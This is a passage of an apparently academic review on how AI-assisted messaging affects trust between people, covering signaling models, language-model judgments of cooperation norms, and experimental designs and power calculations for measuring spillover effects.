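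Participants mostly used AI for help with difficult moments in close relationships, many only when they had run out of other ideas. Several preferred AI to friends because friends "almost always take your side", as one put it. Participants said that AI calmed them, kept quarrels from growing and helped them see the other person's view. Some worried about losing what made them distinctive, or began to doubt themselves. Participants disagreed about whether AI would improve their relationships in the long run.

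The belief that AI is a neutral judge is open to some doubt, because the AI gets only one person's account of a quarrel. Wan and Hwang did not interview the partners, friends and relatives concerned, so they could not check whether the advice was fair to them. They also recruited people by asking for users of AI advice, so anyone who had tried it once, found that it made matters worse and given up was less likely to come forward. The interviews are good evidence of why some people find such advice helpful, but they can't establish that relationships improve.

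Wan and Hwang argue that using AI for help with thinking may strike the other person as a sign of care, whereas using it for help with writing suggests a lack of effort. They also cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2024) that complicates this. People thought that a friend who used AI for help with a message had made less effort, and were less satisfied with the relationship. But advice from AI and advice from another person did not differ clearly in their effect on satisfaction, so some of the negative reaction may be to seeking outside help of any kind.

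### Overestimating other people's use

In September 2026, Setionago reported a gap between how much people think others rely on AI to communicate and how much they say they do themselves. This matters for trust because somebody who thinks everyone else sends machine-written messages has a reason to discount the messages they get.

Such a gap may arise because people overestimate how much others use AI, but they may also underreport their own use, which is plausible given that some Americans told YouGov they had hidden how much they use AI. The gap could also arise without any mistake, because AI use is very uneven. On Freelancer.com, 47% of the workers with access to the AI button used it for fewer than a tenth of their applications, while 26% used it for more than nine-tenths.

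Suppose that seven people in a group of ten use AI for 5% of their messages and the other three use it for 95%, so the average is 32%. If a survey asks whether others use AI more than you do, seven of the ten will correctly say yes. A majority can therefore say yes without anyone overestimating how much others use AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing people's average self-reported use with their average guess about others, as long as the self-reports are honest. Only logs of actual use, like those from Freelancer.com, can confirm that.

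### Recipients' trust and short follow-up

None of these field studies uses recipients' trust in the sender as its main outcome. The closest are the two studies of Freelancer.com, which measure how employers acted on what they read, and the trial of teaching assistants, in which recipients were asked what they thought of the feedback but not of the person who gave it. So the field evidence can't confirm or refute the laboratory finding that people like a sender less once they know AI helped.

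The gap has practical causes. A company keeps records on its own users, but the person who receives an AI-drafted email may use another provider. Asking recipients about AI can also change their answers. When Zhu and Molnar merely told readers that AI might have written an email, their opinion of its sender fell, so a survey that mentions AI would lower the trust it was meant to measure. A survey would avoid this if it asked only about the sender and researchers then matched the answers with logs of AI use.

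Researchers could partly measure changes in trust with data that platforms already hold. eBay records feedback between buyers and sellers, and employers and freelancers on Freelancer.com rate each other after a job. But only people who made a deal leave ratings. An employer who distrusts an applicant's cover letter and hires someone else doesn't rate that applicant, so ratings could stay high while trust in applicants falls.

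Short follow-up is also a problem, because people adapt. The main eBay comparison covers six weeks on either side of the change, and Cui and colleagues' data cover about five months after the launch of the AI button. Five months was long enough for employers to start discounting tailored letters, but perhaps not for workers to stop tailoring them or for newcomers without reviews to leave the site. A trial that ended in the first weeks might have found better letters and a few more callbacks but missed most of the employers' response.

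Effects can also outlast the use of a tool. Some of Wan and Hwang's participants said they had learned to handle conversations better and so needed AI less. If that is common, usage would fall just when the tool had helped people most, and a study that ended when they stopped using it would miss the benefit.

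## Models of a population in which most people use AI to communicate

Most experiments end long before recipients could adapt as the employers on Freelancer.com did. A participant reads one message from a stranger and interprets it with habits formed when people mostly wrote their own messages. Over several years, recipients may learn how often careless people now send carefully written messages. Ideas of good manners can also change. If most condolence letters run to a full page, two sincere lines may start to look cold, and people who never use AI are then held to a standard set by those who do.

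Both groups in an experiment live in the same society, so random assignment doesn't solve this problem. Researchers therefore make assumptions about how people write and read, and use models to work out what follows.

### A thoughtful note

Suppose a woman comes home from hospital, and half of her colleagues care how she is. Those who care write a thoughtful note 80% of the time. The others do so 20% of the time, out of politeness. If *q* is the share of colleagues who care, and *h* and *l* are the rates at which caring and uncaring colleagues write, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the writer of a note cares:

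*qh* / (*qh* + (1 − *q*)*l*) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

The same calculation for colleagues who stay silent gives 20%. Now suppose everyone has a chatbot and the rates rise to 95% and 70%.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues who write a note | 50% | 82.5% |
| Chance that someone who wrote cares | 80% | 58% |
| Chance that someone who stayed silent cares | 20% | 14% |
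| Average belief that a colleague cares | 50% | 50% |
| Correct guesses about who cares | 80% | 62.5% |

The average belief with AI is 0.825 × 0.576 + 0.175 × 0.143 = 0.50. It has to be 50%, because half of the colleagues care and the woman knows how often each kind writes. A survey of average trust would therefore find no change. But she now learns much less from each note. If she guesses that writers care and silent colleagues don't, she is right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

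### Before and after recipients learn

The table assumes that the recipient knows the new rates. If she hasn't noticed the change, she still believes that a colleague who writes a note has an 80% chance of caring and one who doesn't has a 20% chance. Because 82.5% of her colleagues now write, her average belief rises to 0.825 × 0.8 + 0.175 × 0.2 = 69.5%. In this model, trust rises when the tool arrives and returns to 50% as recipients learn the new rates. A short experiment would measure only the rise. The extra pence that readers sent to AI-assisted writers in Röttger and colleagues' trust game may be a temporary gain of this kind, since nobody had told those readers about AI.

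Learning removes about 40% of the error that AI adds to her beliefs. Error is measured here as the average squared difference between her belief and the truth, counting 1 for a colleague who cares and 0 for one who doesn't. It is 0.16 without AI, 0.265 with AI before she learns, and 0.223 afterwards. The rest of the added error remains because many uncaring colleagues now send the same note as caring ones.

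*LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) looked for the same division in real text. Chen and Chen asked four openly available language models to polish messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity and politeness. They also trained a program to estimate those ratings from the original wording. After Llama 3.1 8B had polished the messages, the correlation between the program's toxicity estimates and the human ratings fell from 0.83 to 0.35. Retraining the program on polished text raised the correlation to 0.53, recovering 39% of the loss (close to the 40% above only by coincidence). Simply telling a language model that the text had been polished and asking what the original writer felt recovered 6%.

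Chen and Chen also simulated a population in which half of the senders polish their messages with AI. Among the most hostile tenth of senders, the program found 73% of those who wrote unaided and 6% of those who polished. All the readers were programs, so the figures describe automated moderation better than a friend reading a text. The results also depend heavily on the amount of rewriting. Llama changed 36% of the words or word fragments in a message, while Qwen3 14B changed 10% and preserved at least 94% of every signal. Irony and empathy survived even Llama's rewriting.

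### Who loses credibility

In the example, once the woman has learned the new rates, her average belief that a caring colleague cares falls from 68% to 55%, and her average belief that an uncaring colleague cares rises from 32% to 45%. For a caring colleague who refuses to use AI, and so still writes 80% of the time, the average is 49%, about what she would believe about a colleague picked at random. Bogliacino and colleagues' players may have been reacting in a similar way when they seldom trusted partners who sent no promise even though a ready-made one was available.

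Caring colleagues would do better if nobody had the AI tool, but since others have it, each of them does better by using it. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) uses a game about email to show more generally that access to a cheap technology can leave its users worse off.

People with no other way to prove themselves probably suffer most. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) gives the example of a student in a country without a working accreditation system who writes to a professor abroad. A thoughtful email used to show both ability and motivation, and this student had no other way to show them, whereas a student from a well-known university can still point to the university.

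Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe two ways an action can prove something about a person's mind. It can require more than someone who doesn't care would give, or it can require knowledge that only a sincere person would have. A good apology offers both kinds of proof, because it takes effort and shows that the writer understands what went wrong, but AI weakens both.

### What the result depends on

The loss of information comes mainly from assuming that AI raises how often uncaring people write (from 20% to 70%) much more than how often caring people do (from 80% to 95%). If instead the caring colleagues write poorly in the woman's language, AI might raise their rate from 50% to 95% and that of uncaring colleagues only from 10% to 15%. AI would then raise the share of her guesses that are right from 70% to 90%.

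Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, build a more general model on the same idea. A sender's pitch depends on expertise, effort, chance and a boost from AI that differs between senders. If the boost is much larger for experts, AI makes experts easier to identify. If experts and novices get about the same boost on average, readers identify experts less accurately, because the boost still varies from person to person and readers can't tell how much of a good pitch is due to AI.

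In their 2023 test of the model, 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches with and without ChatGPT, and 801 people with hiring or investing experience judged the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT increased the judges' errors by 4% to 9%. But among writers from countries where English is not a main language, experts gained more from ChatGPT than novices did, and judges became more accurate. The average loss is modest and may not be stable. Gans (2024), in *How will Generative AI impact Communication?*, cites an earlier version of the same research in which the estimated loss of information was about 2%.

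The example also treats all notes as alike, whereas real senders can try to write a better one. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models what happens when they do. In a simplified version with invented numbers, being recognised as able is worth 10 units of effort to an applicant. Each unit of quality in a letter takes a weak applicant 2 units of effort and a strong one 1. The strong applicant has to write a letter of quality 5 to deter the weak one from matching it, which takes 5 units of effort. If AI cuts the effort per unit of quality to 0.5 and 0.4, the letter has to reach quality 20, which takes the strong applicant 8 units. The reader can still tell the applicants apart, but the strong one now works harder to be recognised, even though each unit of quality takes less effort.

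Gans's model, by contrast, predicts that conscientious senders put in less effort. Recipients sometimes notice how much work went into a message, and AI makes this less likely. A smaller effort is then enough to keep careless senders from imitating conscientious ones. In one of Gans's examples, halving the chance that recipients notice a given effort cuts the chance that they notice a conscientious sender's effort to a quarter of what it was, because the sender also tries less. Records from Freelancer.com fit parts of both models. Letters became more tailored, as Vaccari's model would suggest, but workers sent most of those written with the AI button within a minute.

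### What would restore the signal

The woman can look for a signal that AI doesn't make easier to send, such as a phone call. Suppose caring colleagues phone her 60% of the time and the others 15%, whether or not they have written. If a colleague sends a note and calls, the chance that the colleague cares is 84%, slightly higher than it was after a note alone before AI. If a colleague sends a note but doesn't call, the chance is 39%. A note without a call now slightly lowers her estimate that the sender cares, even if the sender is a caring colleague who is too shy to phone.

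Vaccari calls such evidence a hard signal and gives the example of a supervised work trial. In the model, more capacity for trials can leave readers knowing less, because the AI company may respond by changing its product and prices to serve weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest conversation, because someone who has to answer unexpected questions can't prepare every reply. They also suggest reputation systems and a reliable way to tell AI-written messages from others. Labels on AI-written messages would let a note written without AI keep its old value, provided that people who used AI could not leave the label off.

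Reputation may be a weak substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimated a labour-market model from Freelancer.com data. In that model, the characteristics employers could see, including a worker's record on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

### Reputation and the norms of language models

Reputations pass between people, so they can affect cooperation across a whole population. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) explains that in direct reciprocity, the same two people meet repeatedly and each can return the other's help. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who are known to have helped others. For example, a man who jump-starts a stranger's car may never see the stranger again, but his neighbours hear about it and are more willing to help him.

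This works only if people agree on what earns a good reputation, and in particular on whether refusing to help someone with a bad reputation is wrong. People increasingly ask chatbots such questions. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2026) studies what would happen if people followed the answers. The chatbot in this study advises people rather than writing their messages, but it could similarly change how they treat each other.

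Pires and colleagues wrote 43,200 prompts describing one person who helps or refuses to help another. They varied the names, the recipient's reputation and the situation, such as a request for money or food, and asked 21 language models whether the first person was now good or bad. The average answers give a social norm, which is the probability that the person is judged good for each of the four combinations of action (helping or refusing) and recipient's reputation (good or bad).

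| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing a bad person | Cooperation when everyone agrees on reputations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Image score | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |

Under all four norms, helping a good person is good and refusing to help one is bad. Twenty of the 21 models made both of these judgments. The models differed in how they judged helping or refusing a bad person, and most fell between image score and simple standing.

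The percentages come from a simulation of 100 people, each of whom follows one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only people with a good reputation.

1. Two people meet. One can pay a cost *c* to give the other a benefit *b*, which is five times as large.
2. Everyone else judges the donor by the norm taken from the language model. One time in a hundred, a person who means to help fails to, and one judgement in a hundred comes out wrong.
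3. Reputations settle, and they determine how much each strategy earns.
4. People compare earnings with one another and tend to copy strategies that pay better. If a strategy earns *d* more than someone's own, the chance of copying it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), or 73% when *d* is 1. Occasionally someone picks a strategy at random.

The cooperation rate is the long-run share of meetings in which the donor helps. It is low under shunning because a donor who meets someone with a bad reputation gets one too, whether or not they help, so bad reputations spread.

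Llama 3.3 70B, whose norm was closest to stern judging, produced the most cooperation when everyone agreed on reputations but almost none when people kept their opinions to themselves. When opinions are private, each disagreement creates another. For example, if Anna thinks Carl is bad and Ben thinks he is good, Anna refuses to help Carl, and Ben concludes that Anna is bad because she refused a good person. Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose norm was close to image score, produced moderate cooperation in both cases, because observers who look only at the action don't need to agree about Carl.

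In the model, one round of gossip per person reduces disagreements to 37% of their original number. The best norm therefore depends on how much people talk, and a company needs to know this to choose a norm for its chatbot. Telling language models to maximise cooperation didn't reliably help. When Pires and colleagues did this with several models, all of them moved towards image score, which does well when opinions are private but gives only 51% cooperation when they are public.

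These results depend on the strong assumption that everyone consults the same language model and adopts its judgement completely. Pires and colleagues cite an analysis in which only about 1.9% of ChatGPT messages sought personal advice or help with decisions about other people, and they note that nobody has tested whether people follow a chatbot's judgements in such dilemmas. The language models they tested, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also out of date. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* criticises classic models of indirect reciprocity for holding norms fixed. Pires and colleagues also hold the norm fixed while strategies evolve, so their results show how people might adapt to a chatbot's norm, but not whether they would eventually reject it.

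*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) uses a similar process of imitation to study whether people choose to use AI at all. In the model, people copy whoever earns more, and average earnings can end up lower than they would be without AI. The loss comes from a decline in the quality of AI output, not from distrust. If using AI becomes a habit, the loss can spread from one task to another.

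### Predictions that experiments bear out

The note model assumes that AI raises the rate of kind messages most among people who don't mean them. Promises in Bogliacino and colleagues' trust game followed this pattern. Their figures imply that when ChatGPT's promises were available, the share of players making a promise rose from about 67% to 85% among trustworthy players and from about 34% to 74% among those who went on to keep the money. That change alone would have made promises less reliable, but players kept them about as often as before because more players behaved well when AI promises were available. The note model treats caring as fixed, whereas making a promise may have led some people to keep it. A sender who lets a chatbot write a kind note might likewise feel obliged to visit, though no experiment has tested this.

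The model also predicts that recipients will learn, as employers on Freelancer.com did, but Zhu and Molnar found that readers of everyday messages were no warier after seven months. When told that AI might have written a cover letter, readers in their first experiment judged as if the chance were 14%, the lowest figure among the four kinds of message, though the groups were small. One explanation is that an employer finds out whether a freelancer finishes the job, but someone who gets a warm thank-you note rarely discovers how much the writer meant it. If so, the temporary rise in trust could last for years between friends. Participants also guessed that only 34% of their friends, relatives and close colleagues had ever used a chatbot to write to others, a smaller share than they guessed for Americans in general.

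The prediction that recipients will turn to costlier evidence has better support. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiments, demand for background checks and market research rose by 6% to 9% when writers could use ChatGPT. The evidence that people who write without AI will be worse off is less direct. It comes from employers' reactions to letters written without the AI button and from the suspicion that carried over to a second message in Cao and Li's study.

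### Data for calibrating the models

To estimate the note model, researchers would need to know how often caring and uncaring people write, with and without AI. They would also need a measure of caring that doesn't depend on the message, such as whether a colleague later offers a lift to the hospital. Galdin and Silbert had equivalent records for job applications, covering each letter, the time spent on it and, for hired workers, how the job turned out. They estimated their model only on data from before ChatGPT, because the model assumes that better workers send better letters, and this no longer seemed to hold afterwards. In their simulated market without informative letters, total gains to workers and employers fell by 1%, but workers' gains fell by 4%.

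The note model also leaves out differences in how much people use AI. Among Zhu and Molnar's participants, those with household incomes above $100,000 used chatbots to write to others on 2.8 of the previous 14 days, compared with 1.9 days for those with incomes below $50,000. If richer people adopt these tools first, poorer people who write unaided may face the higher standard before they have the means to meet it.

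Pires and colleagues' model needs different data. An experimenter could describe a refusal to help, ask people to judge it, then show some of them a chatbot's verdict and ask again. The model assumes that everybody changes their mind, and the share who actually do could replace that assumption. The experimenter could also ask the same people to discuss the case and measure how much they agree afterwards. In the model, the level of agreement determines whether stern judging produces the most cooperation or almost none.

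## Randomising a feature whose effects reach other people

Companies usually try out a new feature with an A/B test, in which they give it to a random half of their users and compare the average outcomes of the two halves. The comparison is valid only if what happens to one user doesn't depend on who else has the feature. Statisticians call this condition the stable unit treatment value assumption, and they call violations of it interference. An AI writing tool will almost certainly cause interference, because one person has the tool and someone else reads the message.

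### A loss that the usual test misses

Suppose a messaging app adds a button that drafts messages, and regularly asks users whether they trust the people who write to them. Without the button, 60% say yes. If everyone who wrote to them had the button, 56% would. The company gives the button to a random half of its users. About half of each user's contacts now have it, whether or not the user does, so trust falls to 58% in both groups. The company sees no difference between the groups and launches the button for everyone, after which trust falls to 56%.

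Let *d* be the effect on a person's trust of having the button, and *s* the effect of all their contacts having it. If the second effect grows in proportion to the share of contacts with the button, then

A/B test: (*d* + *s*/2) − *s*/2 = *d*

full launch: *d* + *s*

In the example, *d* is 0 and *s* is −4. More users would only make the estimate of zero more precise. Testing on 10% of users wouldn't help, because both groups would lose 0.4 points and the loss would again cancel out. Comparing trust before and after the test would show the fall, but couldn't rule out another cause, such as a news story about AI scams in the same month.

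An A/B test can also overstate a feature's benefit when users compete. If a drafting button on a freelancing site helps its users win jobs from people without it, the test will show a gain, though a full launch may create no additional jobs.

### Platforms that ran both kinds of test

In *Graph Cluster Randomization*, Ugander, Karrer and colleagues (2013) proposed a remedy for social networks, which is to divide the network into clusters of closely connected people and randomise whole clusters instead of individuals. Some platforms have since run this kind of test alongside the usual one, and the comparison shows how large the error from randomising individuals can be.

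*Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-week test of a new reply layout for Facebook Stories, posts that viewers can answer with an emoji or text. The new layout hid the row of emojis behind a single thumb or heart. Viewers who had it sent about 24% fewer emoji replies, whether they were randomised individually or in clusters. Emoji replies received fell by 6.4% under cluster randomisation (margin of error 0.9 points), but showed no clear change under individual randomisation (up 0.7%, margin of error 2.4 points).

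Every reply sent is received by someone, so after a full launch, replies received should fall about as much as replies sent. The cluster test detected roughly a quarter of that loss, and the individual test detected none. The cluster test underestimated the loss because only about 40% of interactions took place within clusters, so people in treated clusters still got many replies from viewers with the old layout.

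In another Facebook test, the usual method of randomising individual users exaggerated the benefit. The company moved job adverts with few applications higher up the page and counted applications to jobs that had not yet received any. The estimated increase was 72% when it randomised individual users and 50% when it randomised whole commuting zones. Users with the new ranking had often applied to these jobs first, so later applications from the control group no longer counted.

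*Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (Min, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports two simultaneous tests of changes that encouraged users to share videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. Shares rose by 7.8% with individual randomisation and by 26.6% with cluster randomisation. People who receive a video tend to share something in return, and in the individual test many of those people were in the control group, which narrowed the measured difference.

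None of these tests measured trust, but the Stories layout, like an AI writing tool, changed what one person sent and another received.

### How well communities contain the effect

A community can be a cluster that software finds in a network, or an existing group such as an office team or a school class. Its members also write to outsiders, which weakens the test. Suppose a share *c* of each person's contacts are in that person's community, and half of the communities get the button. The share of a person's contacts who have the button is then *c* + (1 − *c*)/2 in treated communities and (1 − *c*)/2 in the others. The difference is *c*, so the test estimates *d* + *cs* instead of *d* + *s*.

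A test needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large, because the required sample grows with the square of the shrinkage. The table applies this rule to the 4-point loss, using the degree of separation that three platforms achieved.

| Way of dividing users | Contacts or interactions inside the group | Loss the test would show | People needed, relative to full separation |
|---|---|---|---|
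| Random halves | about 0% | 0 points | no number is enough |
| LinkedIn, 10,000 equal communities | 20% | 0.8 | 25 times |
| Facebook Stories clusters | 40% | 1.6 | 6 times |
| Kuaishou clusters | 45% | 1.8 | 5 times |
| Fully separate communities | 100% | 4 | 1 |

Larger communities include more of their members' contacts but leave fewer communities to compare. Karrer and colleagues found that communities of very unequal size gave a better compromise than communities of equal size. The Kuaishou communities averaged about 5,000 people, and the largest had almost 250,000.

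If a company can't divide its users into well-separated communities, it can run one test that randomises individual users and another that randomises whole communities, then check whether the results differ. A clear difference is evidence of interference. When most contacts cross community lines, finding no clear difference is only weak evidence against interference.

### Treating the people around a recipient

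*Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that avoids dividing up the whole network. The LinkedIn team picked individuals, called egos, and randomly gave the feature to either all or none of each ego's contacts. They measured only the egos. If the egos' own access to the feature is the same in both groups, the difference between the groups is *s*, the effect of other people's use. If the egos get whatever their contacts get, the difference is *d* + *s*, the effect of a full launch.

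In one early test, a new way of ranking posts reduced engagement by 5% among the people who had it but raised their comments, likes and reshares by 16%. People who did not have the new ranking but whose contacts did became 3.1% more engaged. An A/B test that measured only engagement would have made the new ranking look worse than the old one.

This design suits an AI writing tool. For each person in a chosen set (the egos), the company would give the tool to everyone who writes to them or to nobody who does, then ask the egos how much they trust the people who write to them. Each contact can be assigned to only one ego, so some of an ego's contacts are left out of that ego's assignment. The early LinkedIn test allowed at most 20% to be left out, in which case a 4-point loss of trust would appear as a loss of at least 3.2 points.

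The method needs many more people than it measures. To measure about 200,000 egos, LinkedIn had to assign 10 million people, or 50 for each ego. According to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026), a later version increased the sample fivefold. Because contacts change, Saint-Jacques and colleagues advise against using clusters more than a month old. That rules out a long test, but readers of personal messages may take many months to adjust to AI.

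### Switching the tool on by conversation

When two strangers meet once in a laboratory, randomising pairs is enough, because neither has another conversation that the tool could affect. In ordinary life, someone who gets an AI-assisted message from one friend may become suspicious of all their friends.

*Multiple Randomization Designs* (2024) describes a way to study this in markets, where buyers and sellers each deal with many others. For messages, the app would randomly select half of all senders and half of all recipients, and offer the button only in conversations where it had selected both people. That would leave three kinds of conversation without AI. If there were no interference, recipients would trust senders equally in all three.

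Suppose trust is 60% when the app has selected neither person, 59% when it has selected only the recipient, and 57% when it has selected both and the sender can use AI. The fall from 60% to 59% is a spillover, because these recipients are reading messages from people without the button but also get AI-assisted messages from others. Measuring it would test in the field whether suspicion carries over from one message to the next, as it did in Cao and Li's study. A company that compared only the 57% and the 59% would find a loss of 2 points when the full loss is 3. *Randomization Inference in Two-Sided Market Experiments* (2025) provides tests for the spillover from each side.

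The design requires software that can switch a tool on for one conversation and off for the next. Recipients still encounter the tool in only half their conversations, so the design can detect spillover with few resources but can't directly show what a full launch would do. Most people both send and receive messages, so a real app would have to give each person two separate assignments, one as a sender and one as a recipient.

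### Varying the share of people with the tool

Researchers can measure how the effect grows as more people get the tool by using a two-stage design, also called a randomised saturation design. They randomly assign each community a share of members who will get the tool, then randomly choose which members those are. The tool might, for example, raise its own users' trust by 1 point while messages that other people send with it lower trust by up to 4 points.

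| Share of the community with the button | Trust among people without it | Trust among people with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | n/a |
| Half | 58% | 59% |
| All | n/a | 57% |

In communities where half have the button, people with it score 1 point higher than people without it. This is the direct effect, the only one an A/B test would measure. People without the button in those communities score 2 points lower than people in communities with no buttons, which is the spillover on non-users. The effect of a full launch is the difference between 57% and 60%. The discussion-group experiment by Møller and colleagues had no partly treated groups like these.

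Testing intermediate shares of AI use matters because the harm may not grow steadily as the share rises. The replicant effect among Airbnb hosts and the largest losses in the bargaining game both appeared in mixed settings. If trust is lowest when about half of messages involve AI, an experiment that compares only "none" with "all" will miss the worst stage, which a gradual rollout could prolong for months.

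The interpretation of the table rests on two assumptions, which Liu, Shaikh and Zhong (2026) set out in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*. The first is that tools in one community don't affect people in another. The second is that, within a community, only the number of other people with the tool matters, not who they are. The second assumption would fail in an office where AI-written praise from the manager does more damage than AI-written praise from a colleague. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) drops the first assumption and finds that the best design may then be neither all-or-nothing treatment nor the same share treated in every community.

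The usual formulas are also unreliable when there are few communities at each share, so Liu and colleagues use a permutation test. If there is no spillover, people without the tool would have given the same answers whichever share their community had drawn. The researcher can shuffle the shares among the communities, recalculate the difference each time, and see how often it is at least as large as the real one. In their small example, two communities have 60% treated and two have 20%. Those shares can be assigned in only six ways, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/6, or 0.17, and even a huge effect could not reach the usual 0.05 threshold. Three communities at each share allow 20 arrangements and a smallest *p*-value of exactly 0.05, while four at each share allow 70 arrangements and a smallest *p*-value of 0.014.

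The design randomised communities, so only comparisons between communities can provide evidence about spillover. Shuffling the labels among individuals would be a mistake because it would create thousands of arrangements and a misleadingly small *p*-value. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) gives sample-size formulas for such experiments and examines how much precision they can lose, compared with simpler ones, if there is no spillover.

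### Crossing actual use with believed use

The designs above measure the effect of giving people a tool, but they don't explain it. Recipients may respond to the wording, or to the belief that a machine produced it. Bogliacino and colleagues changed both, because recipients knew about the ChatGPT promises whenever senders could use them. Godazgar and colleagues changed only the belief, since people made every decision. An experimenter can separate the two effects by randomising the wording and the belief independently in a factorial design, as Gao and colleagues did with machine translation in 2014. The table gives invented trust rates for such a design.

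| | Recipient believes no AI was used | Recipient believes AI was used |
|---|---|---|
| Written without AI | 56% | 50% |
| Written with AI | 60% | 52% |

Using AI raises trust by 4 points when readers don't believe AI was used and by 2 points when they do. Believing that AI was used lowers trust by 6 points when the text was written without AI and by 8 points when it was written with it. An experiment that compared only openly disclosed AI use with ordinary writing would find 52% against 56%, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the AI writes badly. An experiment that kept the AI secret would find 60% against 56%, but that gain lasts only as long as nobody suspects AI use.

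With all four rates, the experimenter can also estimate trust among recipients who are unsure whether AI was used. If their trust is an average of the two columns, weighted by the probability *q* they assign to AI use, the rate for an AI-assisted message is 60 − 8*q*. This is higher than the rate for an ordinary, unsuspected message as long as *q* is below 50%. Zhu and Molnar assumed the same kind of averaging when they estimated how strongly readers suspected AI. An experiment could test this assumption by adding a group of unsure recipients.

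Two of the four cells require false statements about who wrote a message. Laboratories sometimes allow this if they tell participants the truth afterwards, but a company can hardly lie to its customers. An honest alternative is to draw messages from two pools, one where 90% of messages involved AI and one where 10% did, and tell recipients which pool theirs came from. Recipients' beliefs about AI use then differ between pools, while actual use varies within each. Because nine in ten messages in each pool are of the same kind, measuring the effect of the text takes almost three times as many people as it would with an even split.

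A factorial design otherwise uses participants efficiently, because each one counts towards both comparisons. A sample large enough to detect a 5-point effect of the text will also detect a 5-point effect of belief. Detecting a 5-point interaction, such as AI improving trust 5 points more when recipients don't know about it, takes four times the sample, because an interaction is a difference between two differences.

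### How many people a test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two trust rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group, or arm, is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. In Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment, the trust rate was 56% with human messages and 51% with AI promises. To detect that difference, *n* must be 7.84 × 0.496 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per arm.

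Bogliacino and colleagues had about 180 pairs per arm, enough to detect a difference of about 15 points. If the true difference was 5 points, they had roughly a 16% chance of finding it. They chose their sample for 90% power to detect an effect as large as the one in Charness and Dufwenberg's original experiment, which compared messages with no messages. The difference between two kinds of message is naturally smaller.

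Randomising communities raises the number again, because people in the same community tend to give similar answers. The intracluster correlation, *ρ*, is the share of all the variation in answers that lies between communities. With *m* people per community, the sample has to be larger by the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 20 people per community and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so the test needs about 3,040 people per arm instead of 1,560.

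| People measured per community | Design effect | People per arm | Communities per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 1,870 | 375 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 3,040 | 152 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 9,280 | 93 |

Beyond a certain point, extra people in the same community add almost no information. With this correlation, a community never provides more information than 20 independent people would, however large it is, so a test needs at least 78 communities per arm. The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot. If it were 0.10, the design effect for communities of 20 would be 2.9. These figures also assume that people write only to others in their own community. If only 40% of contacts are inside the community, the sample has to grow by a further factor of about six.

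In a two-stage design, the comparison among people without the tool uses only part of each community. If half of a 20-person community has the tool, ten people are left to measure, and the test needs about 226 communities at that share instead of 152.

Data from before the experiment can recover some of the lost precision. If people answered the same trust question before launch, researchers can subtract the part of each later answer that the earlier one predicts. When the two answers have a correlation of *r*, this removes a share *r*² of the variance, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the required sample by a quarter. On Kuaishou, a more elaborate version used several measures of past behaviour to estimate the effect on whether users returned within a week. It cut the variance by 94% and lowered the *p*-value from 0.48 to 0.048, which is barely significant. Whether someone opens an app is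 probably much easier to predict than whether they trust a colleague, so the gain in a trust survey is likely to be smaller.

### No significant difference

A result is statistically significant when the data would be surprising if there were no effect. A result that isn't significant may mean that there is no effect or that the sample was too small to detect one. Bogliacino and colleagues concluded from their 56% and 51% that trust was "the same" with human messages and with AI, but their 95% interval for the difference includes a fall of 15 percentage points.

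To show that an effect is small, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then usually runs two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a fall as large as the margin, and the other whether they rule out an equally large rise. The researcher can call the groups equivalent only if the data rule out both. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

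A margin of 5 points, for example, is slightly smaller than the standard error in Bogliacino and colleagues' data. In their experiment, 100 of 178 players trusted their partner with human messages and 93 of 181 did with AI promises available, a difference of −4.8 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance if the experiment were repeated, is 5.3 points.

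fall of 5 points: (−4.8 + 5) / 5.3 = 0.04, *p* = 0.48

rise of 5 points: (−4.8 − 5) / 5.3 = −1.86, *p* = 0.03

The 90% interval runs from −13.4 to +3.8 points. This rules out a 5-point rise but not a 5-point fall, so the equivalence test fails. The experiment supports neither the claim that AI promises lower trust nor the claim that they leave it unchanged.

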